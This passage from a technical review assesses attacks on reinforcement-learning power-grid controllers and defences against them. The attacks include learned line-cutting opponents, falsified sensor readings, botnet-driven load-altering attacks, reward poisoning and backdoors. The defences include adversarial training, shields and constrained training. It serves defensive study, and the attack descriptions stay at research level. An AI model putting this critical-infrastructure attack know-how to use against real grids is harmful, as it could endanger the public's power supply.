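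These simulated grids did not meet the N-1 criterion to begin with, since some single cuts caused an immediate blackout. The controllers were also not rewarded for keeping spare capacity. Their reward accounted for energy losses and the cost of changing generation, and fell to zero in a blackout. The results therefore show more about how controllers perform when they are not trained to prepare for a lost line than about what learning can achieve.

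Pan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs access to the controller it attacks. An attacker trained only against the KAIST agent reduced the survival of another contest entry, the Nanyang agent, from 451 steps to 98. An attacker trained against the Nanyang agent itself reduced it only to 186, and one trained against a weak baseline controller only to 409. Pan and colleagues infer that an attacker trained against a strong controller learns which lines are critical to the grid, not just the weaknesses of one policy. Keeping a controller's code secret is therefore a poor defence, although the attacker still needs a good simulator of the grid.

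Good performance without an attack also did not reliably predict robustness. On the contest's scale from −100 to 100, the KAIST agent scored 47.9 when unattacked and the Nanyang agent scored 2.7, but the KAIST agent scored lower than the Nanyang agent under two of the three learned attackers. Pan and colleagues suggest that the Nanyang agent may be robust because it combines two policies and picks the better action for each situation.

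### When training against the attacker helps

Pan and colleagues then gave the KAIST agent 100 rounds of ordinary training followed by 100 rounds of adversarial training against their learned attacker. Its average survival under that attacker rose from 46 steps to 333. Without an attack, its average survival rose from 738 steps to the full 864, with no blackout in any test scenario.

Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. After 100 additional rounds against random cuts, the controller survived 746 steps when unattacked but only 24 against the learned attacker. Even the best version kept the grid running for little more than a day on average. Pan and colleagues tested it against random cuts and the attacker it had trained with, but not against a new attacker trained to exploit its remaining weaknesses.

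The survey's own experiments on the 14-bus grid were much less encouraging. Van der Sar and colleagues trained one policy on an unattacked grid and another with an opponent cutting lines, and compared both with two controllers that use no learning. One does nothing, and the other is a greedy search that simulates every available switching action when a line nears its limit and picks the one that minimizes the highest line load.

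| Controller | Steps survived, no attack | Steps survived, lines cut |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Policy trained without an opponent | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Policy trained with an opponent | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 9.0% |

Training with the opponent raised survival under attack by one percentage point but lowered it by 29 points when there was no attack. After the researchers tuned their design choices, the best policy survived only 8.6 per cent of the attacked steps.

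Two differences may explain the conflict with Pan and colleagues. First, they began adversarial training with a controller that already worked, and found training difficult when they started from random weights. Second, they excluded the most destructive cuts, and a policy can learn little from an attack that no action can survive. The survey, by contrast, cites earlier work in which losing certain lines left the grid almost inoperable, and it recommends repeating the tests with a more balanced opponent. The survey's two policies also had somewhat different training settings, so the opponent may not account for the whole gap between them.

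*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) reports evidence for training with an opponent, from a smaller grid of five substations. One of its designs learned to complete an unfamiliar week-long scenario reliably after about 110,000 training steps with an opponent, compared with 770,000 without. The grid wasn't attacked in that scenario, so the result doesn't show how well the policy withstood attacks. The policies could also change any number of lines and substations in one step, which the contests don't allow. The paper leaves larger grids to later work.

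### The same attacks on controllers without learning

The greedy search in the survey's experiments uses no neural network that an attack could fool, yet its survival rate still fell from 100 per cent to 9 per cent. Much of the policies' collapse on that grid must therefore come from the severity of the attacks. Pan and colleagues tested only learned controllers, so their results can't separate the effect of attack severity from the effect of fooling a neural network. *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* reports that, over 100 scenarios with attacks, training a policy with three algorithms in turn works better than using one or two. This comparison ranks the training methods but doesn't measure how hard the attacks were to survive.

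Without attacks, the 14-bus grid is now close to solved. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) compared ways of presenting the grid to a policy, and the policy using the best one completed 96.7 per cent of unfamiliar episodes. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), a controller that searches through possible futures before acting survived 98.4 per cent of the steps, and the best model-free controller survived 91.8 per cent. The survey's policy would have performed respectably beside these controllers before any attack cut a line, so high scores on an unattacked grid are weak evidence of safety under attack.

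*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 contest entry that controls a larger grid without a learned decision rule. The controller proposes actions by optimisation, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. On this grid of 118 buses and 186 lines, it completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios in which an opponent cut lines.

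This opponent was milder than the one Pan and colleagues trained. In each of three regions, it scheduled a roughly two-hour attack about every 32 hours, choosing from a list of 22 lines and favoring heavily loaded ones. It cancelled its attack in a region if any line on that region's list was already out of service. The entrants exploited this rule by having their controller keep one listed line open in each region whenever the load allowed.

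In 764 practice runs, the controller faced 62 attacks in total. When the researchers stopped it from opening these lines, it faced 2,378 attacks, but the number of runs it completed fell only from 706 to 679. The controller could therefore withstand many of the attacks as well as avoid them. A controller that did nothing completed 152 runs.

Keeping a line open to prevent an attack makes sense only against this opponent. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that a real attacker could cut a different line, when the grid would already be one line short. They found the loophole deliberately and reported it, but a policy trained on the same contest could learn to exploit it by trial and error, and its survival figures would then look like evidence of robustness. The researchers propose replacing the fixed opponent with attackers that adapt their timing and targets to cause as much damage as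 possible.

The same team found no measurable benefit from adding learned components to its controller. A learned policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. The team doesn't generalise from these particular models. But the controller made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and each decision could take up to five minutes. Speed, one of the main arguments for learned controllers, therefore matters little for switching at this scale.

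### Attacks that falsify readings

An attack on a controller's observations tests its policy more directly than cutting a line does, because it causes harm only through the controller's own actions. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) reports such an attack on a published learned controller on the 14-bus grid, over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps (four weeks). The table compares the controller's survival time and total reward with and without the attack.

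| Attacker | What it could change | Actions altered per 1,000 steps | Performance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | One more reading at a time, set to zero or scaled by a random factor, for 30 minutes on average | 6 to 34 | Mostly above 90% |
| Gradient-based | Every reading at every step, by up to 10% | 1.7 | Above 90% |
| Learned | Up to three readings, set to zero or a very large number, or a change of up to 10% aimed at a chosen action | 53 | Below 30% |

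The random errors imitate faulty equipment. Their lower figure in the table is for a 20 per cent chance of a new error at each step. Performance dropped below 90 per cent only when a new error appeared at every step. The gradient-based attacker estimates how each reading affects the policy's preference for its best action, then shifts all the readings to weaken that preference. It rarely changed the action. The learned attacker chooses when and how to interfere.

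The experiment by Tjhay and colleagues can't establish that good timing makes false readings dangerous, because the learned attacker could also make larger changes. It could replace several readings with extreme values, while the gradient-based attacker could change none by more than 10 per cent. Zeros alone do not explain the learned attacker's success, since about a fifth of the random errors were also zeros. To separate the effect of timing from that of size, Tjhay and colleagues would have to hold the learned attacker to the 10 per cent limit throughout.

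Extreme values are also easier to notice. A line reading that suddenly drops to zero while the flows around it stay the same should stand out to an operator or to the consistency check described earlier. Tjhay and colleagues describe both of their deliberate attackers as designed to go unnoticed by human experts, but readings of zero or very large numbers are hard to reconcile with that aim.

The 10 per cent limit comes from work on switching policies by Zheng and colleagues (2021), which Tjhay and colleagues describe. Zheng and colleagues stated that state estimation cannot detect changes up to this size, which is doubtful as a general rule. In the three-meter example from the section on theory, lowering only the second reading by 10 per cent leaves a residual of 5.8 megawatts, while a coordinated change of any size leaves none. An attacker who intercepts the data between the check and the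 controller doesn't have to pass the check.

Zheng and colleagues also identified critical moments when a falsified reading does the most damage. Such moments are plausible because many of these controllers act only when a line reaches about 95 per cent of its rating. If a line carries 105 per cent of its rating and its reading is 10 per cent too low, the controller receives a value of 94.5 per cent and does nothing, and the line disconnects after a few steps. The same error on a line at half its rating would have no effect. An attacker who waits for the right moment may therefore need only small changes to the readings, but the results of Tjhay and colleagues neither confirm nor rule this out.

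Their controller could sometimes undo the damage. In one episode under the learned attacker, the grid returned to the state of the unattacked run about 20 steps after a large deviation. A smaller deviation later in the same episode took about 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours, to correct. The controller can recover only if the grid has not already collapsed.

### How far the simulations carry over

The grids in these studies have between 5 and 118 buses, whereas real transmission networks have thousands. A larger network has more routes for power around a lost line, but also more combinations of failures and more readings to falsify, so its size could help either the attacker or the defender. Control of a real grid is also often divided among several controllers. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first benchmark for groups of learned controllers that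 share the switching of lines and the adjustment of generators. An attacker might mislead one controller in such a group and leave the others to compensate for its errors, but none of the experiments above tested this.

Grid2Op's simplified physics exaggerates the effects of some attacks and misses those of others. A run ends when a single load is lost, while a real operator can disconnect some customers to save the rest, so attacks look more destructive than they would be. The simulator also controls voltage and balances power by itself, so it can't reproduce a voltage cascade like the one in Spain and Portugal. Its five-minute steps are too long to show events that last seconds.

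The simulated attacks were easier to carry out than real ones would be. The attackers who cut lines practised on the same simulated grid they later attacked, with no penalty for failed attempts. Those who falsified readings could query the policy repeatedly to see how it responded. A real attacker would need an up-to-date model of the grid and would risk discovery with every attempt. The transfer results show that an attacker may not need access to the controller itself, but Pan and colleagues did not test an attacker with an inaccurate model of the grid.

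No human operator took part in these tests, and the only protection was the simulator's rule for overloaded lines. Tjhay and colleagues envision an assistant that recommends actions to a dispatcher, who can refuse them, but in their simulation the controller acted alone. A dispatcher could stop some of the bad actions, but it is uncertain how many, particularly if the dispatcher sees the same false readings. None of the experiments tested an attacker who both cuts a line and falsifies the readings that would reveal the cut. Such an attack would deprive both the controller and the dispatcher of the information they need to respond.

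Nobody has reported how experienced operators would perform on the scenarios in these studies, with or without an attack. A learned controller that survives 333 steps against a learned attacker could be doing far worse than an operator would, or better. The decision to let a learned controller switch lines depends partly on that comparison.

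## Simulated attacks on voltage, frequency and demand controllers

Many learned controllers adjust a quantity, such as a solar inverter's reactive power, a generator's output or a home battery's charging rate, instead of switching a line. In simulations, small errors in the readings have led such controllers to overload a line, leave voltages too low after a fault and draw more power from the grid. It is less clear whether learning causes these failures. Of nine studies that attacked such controllers, only two report giving a conventional controller the same false readings, and those two reached opposite conclusions.

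### Learned and conventional controllers under the same attack

The earlier comparison, *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, tested three controllers of generators, inverters and batteries on a 6-bus example grid and the standard 39-bus test grid. Two were model-free policies trained with the common algorithms PPO and A2C, and the third was a model predictive controller that used the DC approximation of power flow.

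The attacker had no model of the grid and did not know the policies' weights. It could see the controller's readings, test which actions different inputs produced, and shift the readings by up to 5 per cent on a normalised scale. In one attack, it tried to change the controller's action as much as possible. The table gives the average reward, which is reduced by energy losses, overloaded lines and voltage violations.

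| Controller | 6 buses, no attack | 6 buses, attack | 39 buses, no attack | 39 buses, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive | −0.67 | −0.73 | −1.41 | −2.44 |
| PPO policy | −0.13 | −5.91 | −2.91 | −15.44 |
| A2C policy | −0.31 | −3.06 | −1.42 | −8.21 |

On the 39-bus grid, the PPO policy lost about 12 times as much reward as the conventional controller, and the A2C policy nearly 7 times as much. The averages are noisy. Random errors of the same size raised the PPO policy's reward on that grid, from −2.91 to −1.72.

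Another attack was designed to push a chosen line to its limit. On the 6-bus grid, it made the PPO policy charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded the line for more than 8 of 24 hours. Under this attack, the conventional controller kept about three times as much spare capacity on the line, on average, as either learned policy.

Shereen, Kazari and Dán found the opposite in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, using a simulated 380-volt microgrid, a small grid that can run disconnected from the main one. Each of its four generators had its own voltage controller, which acted 200 times a second. The attacker knew the microgrid's electrical parameters and could shift every generator's voltage reading by up to 38 volts and its frequency reading by up to 0.6 hertz. The attacker used reinforcement learning to find the most damaging errors,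 training against one type of controller at a time. The table shows how far the true voltage strayed from 380 volts.

| Voltage controller | Attack trained against this controller | Most damaging attack trained against any controller |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive | 63 volts | 64 volts |
| Model predictive, local readings only | 51 volts | 51 volts |
| A2C policies | 26 volts | 34 volts |
| PPO policies | 18 volts | 25 volts |

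Attacks trained against the conventional controllers harmed the learned policies more than attacks trained against the policies themselves. Shereen and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the policies' actions, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn what works. The 18-volt figure therefore depends partly on how well the attacker was trained, and a better attacker might exceed even the 25 volts.

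The two studies also use the term "model predictive controller" for different things. The controller on the 39-bus grid solves an optimisation problem with a model of the power flows. The microgrid controller is a feedback rule that adjusts the voltage setpoint until the measured voltage reaches its target. If all four voltmeters read 38 volts too low, this rule will raise the true voltage by about 38 volts. A learned policy that turns each reading directly into a setpoint need not correct the whole apparent error. This could explain its resistance to false data, but such a policy may also react weakly to a real voltage drop.

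The evidence does not show whether learned controllers are generally weaker or stronger than conventional ones under false data. Five of the other seven studies tested no conventional controller, and the abstracts of the remaining two mention none. These studies can show that a learned controller fails, but not that a conventional one would have performed better.

### Why lost reward is a poor measure of harm

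The reward a controller loses can be a misleading measure of an attack, though researchers often use it. Chung and Zhang attacked a policy on a 123-bus test feeder with 20 solar plants. Once an hour, the policy sets the inverters, capacitors, batteries and the tap changers that adjust voltage in steps at transformers. The attacker knew the policy's weights and could shift every voltage reading by up to 10 per cent of the rated voltage. A violation occurs when a bus is more than 5 per cent above or below its rated voltage.

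| Attack | Average reward per day | Voltage violations per hourly step |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 0.54 |
| Readings shifted in a single calculation | −23.34 | 2.50 |
| Readings refined over 20 calculations | −19.96 | 4.53 |

The refined attack reduced the policy's reward less but caused nearly twice as many violations. The reward also counts energy losses and device switching, so it can fall sharply for reasons that customers would never notice.

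An attack on emergency load shedding shows the same thing more clearly. Load shedding disconnects some customers to help the voltage recover when it sags after a short circuit. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022) trained a load-shedding policy on the 39-bus grid, where the voltage had to return to 95 per cent of its rated value within four seconds. The policy's inputs were the voltage at four buses and the remaining load at three, and the attacker could falsify both.

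General-purpose attacks cut the reward from −2,301 to between −5,719 and −9,539, but the share of time that the voltage was below the recovery standard rose only from 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. Wan and colleagues then designed attacks to make the policy shed no load. With the same average change to the readings, these attacks raised the share to between 27 and 39 per cent. Attacks prepared against this policy also raised the share for two other learned policies, by an average of 27 and 15 percentage points.

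The policy did harm here by failing to shed load. A conventional undervoltage relay measures voltage locally, so it would not have depended on the falsified data and could have shed the load, but the experiment did not include one.

Taking no action can also be better than using a learned policy. In *Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management in Microgrids* (2026), learned policies controlled home batteries on the 123-bus feeder while their power readings contained random errors of up to 5 per cent. A standard PPO policy, which was supposed to prevent low voltages, caused about 120 buses to fall below 95 per cent of their rated voltage. With no control action, almost every bus stayed above that level.

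Training for robustness did not help while the policy set the batteries' real power directly. Combining the same training with small, limited adjustments of real and reactive power left the voltage too low at fewer than 15 buses. The failures were also too extreme to describe a working feeder. The total shortfall of about 44 times the rated voltage, spread over some 120 buses, implies an average voltage near 58 per cent of the rated value, at which much real equipment would have disconnected.

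There is less evidence on frequency controllers. Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026), in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, divided the 39-bus grid into three areas and gave each a learned policy for automatic generation control. They added random errors to one area's readings of its frequency and its power exchange with the other areas. The errors disturbed all three areas, and the effects continued for several seconds after the attack ended. They graph the deviations but do not state a maximum in hertz.

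Dini and colleagues attribute the delay to one of the policy's inputs, a running total of the area control error that retains the false values. Conventional automatic generation control commonly uses such a total, so it would probably recover slowly too. Random errors are also a mild test of the policy.

### How false readings can change demand

One building is too small to affect a grid, but thousands acting together can matter as much as a power station. In a load-altering attack, the attacker takes over many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners or car chargers, and switches them all at once. *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) assumes that an air conditioner draws 2 kilowatts, so 50,000 of them would draw 100 megawatts. For comparison, the Mirai network had up to 600,000 hijacked devices.

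If every generator has the typical 5 per cent droop and some spare capacity, extra demand equal to 5 per cent of generating capacity lowers the frequency by about 0.15 hertz once the governors have responded. That is well short of the 0.7-hertz drop at which automatic load shedding began in the relay settings described earlier. The frequency dips further before it settles, however, and on a real grid not every generator responds.

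Overloaded lines may be the greater danger. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) cites simulations of the Polish grid from *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), in which an attacker who controlled less than 5 per cent of demand could start a cascading failure by choosing the right moment. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) reports that one form of grid protection, automatic load shedding, can prevent a large blackout, though the attack may still split the grid or cause some customers to be cut off. *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* (2023) points out that the main study with realistic protection covered only a few attack scenarios and levels of demand.

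A more severe version of the attack adds demand when frequency is low and removes it when frequency is high. This is the reverse of what a governor does, and it can make small frequency swings grow.

An attacker can also alter a building's demand by falsifying the readings its learned controller uses, without tampering with the appliances. Broda-Milian and colleagues tested this attack on a policy that charges and discharges one home battery. The policy's 31 inputs include weather forecasts, electricity prices, solar output and the battery's charge, and the simulation takes much of this data from real Californian homes. The attacker knew the policy's weights. The table gives results as percentages of what the building would draw with no controller.

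| Policy and attack | Electricity use | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fixed charging levels, no attack | 88 | 89 |
| 20 fixed levels, attack that changes the action in any way | 93 | 101 |
| 20 fixed levels, attack that forces the worst action | 327 | 293 |
| 20 fixed levels, attack that reverses charging, errors up to 5% | 96 | 114 |
| Continuous charging rate, attack that reverses charging, errors up to 5% | 124 | 193 |

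The attack in the second row altered about 99 per cent of the policy's actions, but most of them only slightly, so it did little harm. An attack that forced the worst action every time more than tripled the building's electricity use. A battery cannot consume that much energy, so it was presumably drawing power and sending it back repeatedly. This attack was easy to notice because it falsified temperatures by several degrees at every step.

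The study's main contribution was the reversal attack, which tries to make the battery charge when it should discharge, and vice versa. It succeeded in 96 per cent of steps against the policy with a continuous charging rate, but only 26 per cent against the one with fixed levels. After a small error, the fixed-level policy often still charges or discharges as it should. The smoothness bound discussed earlier offers no guarantee for policies like this one, which pick one action from a list, but here it was more robust than the continuous policy and performed about equally well without an attack.

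Broda-Milian and colleagues then limited most errors to 3 per cent and did not alter the clock and solar readings. The false readings as a whole now looked statistically normal, but their hour-to-hour changes did not. Electricity use still rose by nearly 10 per cent with the continuous policy, but by only about 3 per cent with fixed levels.

The experiment involved one battery and no grid, so it cannot show whether such an attack would threaten the power supply. A 5-kilowatt battery that switches from full discharge to full charge adds 10 kilowatts of demand, so 100,000 of them switching together would add 1,000 megawatts, the output of a large power station. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion might withstand one such jump. An attacker would find it difficult to falsify the sensors in so many homes, but could reach them more easily if they all took prices or weather forecasts from the same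 provider.

A timer that charges the battery at fixed hours would not be affected by false temperatures and prices. It would probably save less electricity than the learned policies, but the study compared those policies only with having no controller.

### Subtle attacks, obvious attacks and corrupted training

An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep the false readings small, which usually limits the damage as well. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US energy laboratory, examined this trade-off in *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025). Its researchers trained a policy to hold voltage and frequency steady in a microgrid running on its own, then compared false data, backdoors, reward poisoning and combined attacks on the policy's readings and commands.

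Reward poisoning corrupts the reward signal during training, so that the policy learns to prefer harmful actions. A backdoor is a hidden response planted in a policy that behaves normally until a particular condition appears, one that ordinary tests are unlikely to include. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) names energy pricing as another application in which an attacker could poison the reward. After training, a poisoned policy can do harm even when every measurement is accurate, so checking the measurements for consistency will not detect the attack.

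In the microgrid simulations, very large sensor errors left the controller with no usable information about the system, but operators could detect them fairly easily. Small changes, such as errors that appeared only in certain states or slight changes to the reward, significantly worsened control. Conventional monitoring missed them because it usually checks for impossible or inconsistent readings, and these attacks produced few. Combined attacks had the most severe effects and caused temporary instability in both voltage and frequency.

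An unnoticed attack can keep doing harm for days, whereas operators can respond to an obvious one by switching to a fallback controller. But detecting an attack helps only if there is time to respond, and there may not be enough if the controller acts quickly.

A misread power flow can cause conventional automatic generation control to respond wrongly, as the earlier NERC example showed. The laboratory's researchers therefore overstate the contrast when they argue that learned controllers, unlike traditional ones, depend heavily on real-time observations. Corrupted training is a weakness more specific to learned controllers.

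*Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* (Taher and Sarwat, 2026) also reports instability, in a 14-bus microgrid with six inverter-connected sources. The learned policies worked well until an attacker falsified the measurements or altered the voltage setpoints on their way to the equipment. Conventional control is also exposed to altered setpoints, so that attack provides little evidence about learning in particular.

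### What adversarial training gains and costs

Chung and Zhang used adversarial training to protect their voltage policy. They trained it normally for the first 1,000 of 9,000 simulated days, because strong attacks early in training can make learning unstable. After that, about half of the training updates used falsified voltages from the refined attack.

In a test of 1,200 hourly steps, the ordinary policy had 5,437 voltage violations under the refined attack, and the retrained policy had none. A policy trained only against the simpler, single-calculation attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the refined one. This supports training against the strongest attack available.

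The retrained policy also did slightly better without an attack, with an average reward of −6.73 compared with −7.11 for the ordinary policy. Chung and Zhang suggest that the false readings exposed it to a wider range of conditions. The ordinary policy may also not have been very good, since it had 650 violations with accurate readings. The retrained policy may wear out tap changers and capacitors through frequent switching, as it changed device settings 8.7 times an hour under the simpler attack and 6.2 times under the refined one. The published results don't include a switching rate for normal operation. The tests covered only one feeder, with errors no larger than those used in training.

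Broda-Milian and colleagues found a clearer drawback when they trained a battery policy against a learned attacker. This policy lost less performance than the ordinary policy under every attack they tried, but it used more electricity when there was no attack, and still used more under the weaker attacks. They advise against this training for home batteries in general, though they think it could make sense for a large storage plant whose demand could affect the whole grid.

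## Simulation tests of shields, constrained training and attack detection

Besides adversarial training, engineers can defend a policy with a shield, constrained training or a detector that triggers a fallback when readings look wrong. In simulation, shields and constrained training have greatly reduced violations on some grids, but nearly all these tests used accurate readings. Detectors have been tested on false data and catch most of it, but one built for a frequency controller also flags more than a tenth of clean samples.

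### A one-step veto under line outages

Malik tested the shield described earlier, which simulates each proposed action one step ahead, on the 14-bus grid in Grid2Op. Each run lasted at most 200 five-minute steps, or just under 17 hours. Malik compared a flat policy, which picks grid actions directly, with a hierarchical controller, in which a learned policy proposes a goal for the grid's layout and a lower layer checks each action before carrying it out. The table gives averages over 30 normal runs and 20 stress tests, in which Malik forced a line out of service.

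| Controller | Conditions | Steps survived | Peak line load | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | Normal | 164.3 | 92% | None |
| Flat policy with shield | Normal | 187.6 | 89% | Not reported |
| Random actions with shield | Normal | 102.1 | 96% | Not reported |
| Flat policy | Line outage | 50.4 | 121% | None |
| Flat policy with shield | Line outage | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical controller with shield | Line outage | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |

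The shield tripled the flat policy's survival after an outage, but it did not provide the hard guarantee that Malik claims. Even without an outage, at least two of the 30 shielded runs ended early. After an outage, the average peak load was 114 per cent of a line's rating, well above the limit that the shield was supposed to enforce.

The likely explanation is that the shield replaces a rejected action with no action, as the paper's appendix describes. If the outage has already overloaded a second line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded, and Grid2Op disconnects it a few steps later. The main text instead describes a search for the nearest safe action, so it is unclear which version produced these results.

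The hierarchical controller survived every stress test, but little of that success can be attributed to its shield, which issued an average of 0.25 vetoes per run, or five in 4,000 steps. Malik did not test the hierarchical policy without its shield under these conditions, or include a controller that does nothing. The second comparison matters because the only available actions were disconnecting one line and doing nothing, so a policy that had learned to leave the grid alone would also have triggered few vetoes.

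Twenty successful runs are also weak evidence of a guarantee. A controller with a 14 per cent chance of failing each run would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20.

Malik then tested the trained controller on unfamiliar grids without retraining it. On one, it survived an average of 190.2 steps. On a larger grid, it survived all 200 steps, but so did every other version, including the flat policy with no shield, so that test was too easy to show a benefit from the shield or the hierarchy. The paper also says in one place that the larger grid has 118 buses and in another that it has 59 lines. These figures may describe different grids, because in RL2Grid the 36-substation grid has 59 lines and the 118-bus grids have 186.

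The shield's forecasts also came from the same simulator that ran the test, so its grid model was exact apart from unforeseen events. It would not have this advantage in a control room. The controller received complete and accurate readings as well.

### False data reaching both the shield and the policy

A shield that reads the same false data as the policy can fail along with it. No published grid experiment appears to test this by falsifying the readings of both. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) provides the closest evidence, from the standard laboratory problem of balancing an inverted pendulum. False measurements made the pendulum appear well inside its safe region, so the filter let unsafe actions through and the pendulum left that region.

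Malik's set-up would suit a first grid experiment. According to the appendix, the shield intervenes when it predicts a line load above 98 per cent of the line's rating. If false readings made every predicted load 10 per cent too low, a line could reach almost 109 per cent of its rating before the shield intervened.

### How constrained training puts a price on violations

Constrained training most often uses the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a price $\lambda$ for violations from the reward:

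$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,(V_c-\kappa).$$

As before, $V_c$ is the expected total cost of violations and $\kappa$ is the threshold. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its reward and its violation cost.
2. Adjust the policy to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. Change the price to $\max(0,\ \lambda+\delta(V_c-\kappa))$, where $\delta$ is a small step size.

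For example, with a threshold of 4, a step size of 0.1 and a starting penalty weight of zero, policy costs of 12, 6 and 3 in the first three rounds change the weight to 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9. Because the weight adjusts during training, the designer doesn't have to guess the right value in advance.

When the Lagrange multiplier starts at zero, violations carry no penalty early in training, so this training should be done in a simulator. Su and colleagues class the Lagrangian method among those that encourage a policy to respect limits but do not guarantee that it will.

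### Voltage control on three feeders

The method has worked well for volt-VAR control, which sets voltage regulators, tap changers and capacitors to keep voltages within limits at low cost. *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) trained policies on three standard test feeders with a year of hourly smart-meter data from London, holding back ten random weeks for testing. The reward accounted for energy losses and wear from switching, and the threshold for voltage violations was zero.

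The table gives the average number of violations per week, where one violation is one bus outside its voltage limits for one hour.

| Controller | 4 buses | 34 buses | 123 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no penalty | 1,020 | 1,815 | 341 |
| Learned, fixed penalty of $0.10 per violation | 69 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Learned, fixed penalty of $1 per violation | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Learned, Lagrangian price | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
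| Constrained policy optimization (another learning method) | 9.6 | 27.3 | 1.1 |
| Conventional optimiser, one hour at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The few remaining violations under the Lagrangian price were small, on average much less than 1 per cent of the rated voltage. The fixed penalty of $1 did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from setting the penalty high enough. The adjustable price mainly removed the need to search for that level, but it also made the feeders 1 to 7 per cent cheaper to run than the $1 penalty did.

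With a threshold of zero, the Lagrange multiplier behaves much like a fixed penalty. The measured constraint cost can't be negative, so apart from estimation errors, the multiplier can rise but not fall.

The conventional optimiser had no violations on any feeder, so the reasons to use the learned policy here are cost and computing time, not safety. The learned policy's operating costs were about 5 per cent lower than the optimiser's on the two smaller feeders and 14 per cent lower on the largest. A second optimiser that planned 24 hours ahead beat the learned policy on the 4-bus feeder, but on the larger feeders it couldn't finish one planning step in four hours. Both optimisers had an accurate model of the feeder and knew future demand exactly. Wang and colleagues point out that utilities often lack such a model.

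On the 4-bus feeder, their algorithm needed about 10,000 samples to reach stable performance, compared with 500,000 for constrained policy optimization. Collecting 10,000 hourly samples on a real feeder would take nearly 14 months, although the algorithm can also learn from past operating records.

*Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control* (Chen, 2024) presents a later version that divides a large feeder among several policies, which train together but act separately. It also reports good compliance with the voltage limits in simulation. Neither study describes a test with falsified readings. As explained earlier, an optimally trained constrained policy has no margin to absorb them.

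### Constrained training on a transmission grid

The same method failed on the smallest grid in RL2Grid, a benchmark with 64 constrained tasks of two kinds. One kind constrains failures to meet demand and splitting of the grid. The other caps the total number of overloaded lines, counted at every step, and lines disconnected by an overload. Marchesini and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of PPO on both kinds, using the 14-bus grid and 50 possible switching actions.

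The constrained policies controlled the grid poorly and still often exceeded their thresholds. They also overloaded lines more severely than policies trained without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task so hard to learn that the policies never ran the grid competently.

The timing of the feedback may explain why the method worked on feeders but not in RL2Grid. In volt-VAR control, an action's violations show up in the next hour's voltages. In RL2Grid, a loss of load ends the run, so a simulated month contains at most one such event, and the switching mistake behind it may have come hours earlier. Training also used a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a violation two hours away only 8 per cent of its full weight.

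The thresholds are uncertain. The main text sets the lost-load threshold at 0, but the appendix sets it at 50 and the overload threshold at 0. The appendix labels are probably swapped, because lost load ends the run and a limit of 50 on it could have no effect.

A simple hand-written rule helped far more than the constraints did. Ordinary PPO kept the 14-bus grid running for 74 per cent of the month on average. When Marchesini and colleagues added a rule to do nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its rating, the average rose to 99 per cent. PPO kept the larger grids they tested running for 4 to 7 per cent of the month alone and at most 29 per cent with such rules. They limited training to 48 hours on ordinary processors, so longer training might improve these figures.

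### Measuring danger before a limit breaks

Rare violations give constrained training little to learn from. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, address this with a learned risk score that rises before anything goes wrong. Let $s(x)$ be 0 in a safe state and closer to 1 the worse the violation. The risk score $F$ satisfies

$$F(x)=s(x)+\gamma\,(1-s(x))\,\mathbb{E}[F(x')],$$

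where $x'$ is the next state. If every violation counted as a full 1, a state exactly $N$ steps from its first violation would score $\gamma^N$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 0.37 at 100 steps and 0.90 at 10, so the policy gets a warning long before the limit breaks.

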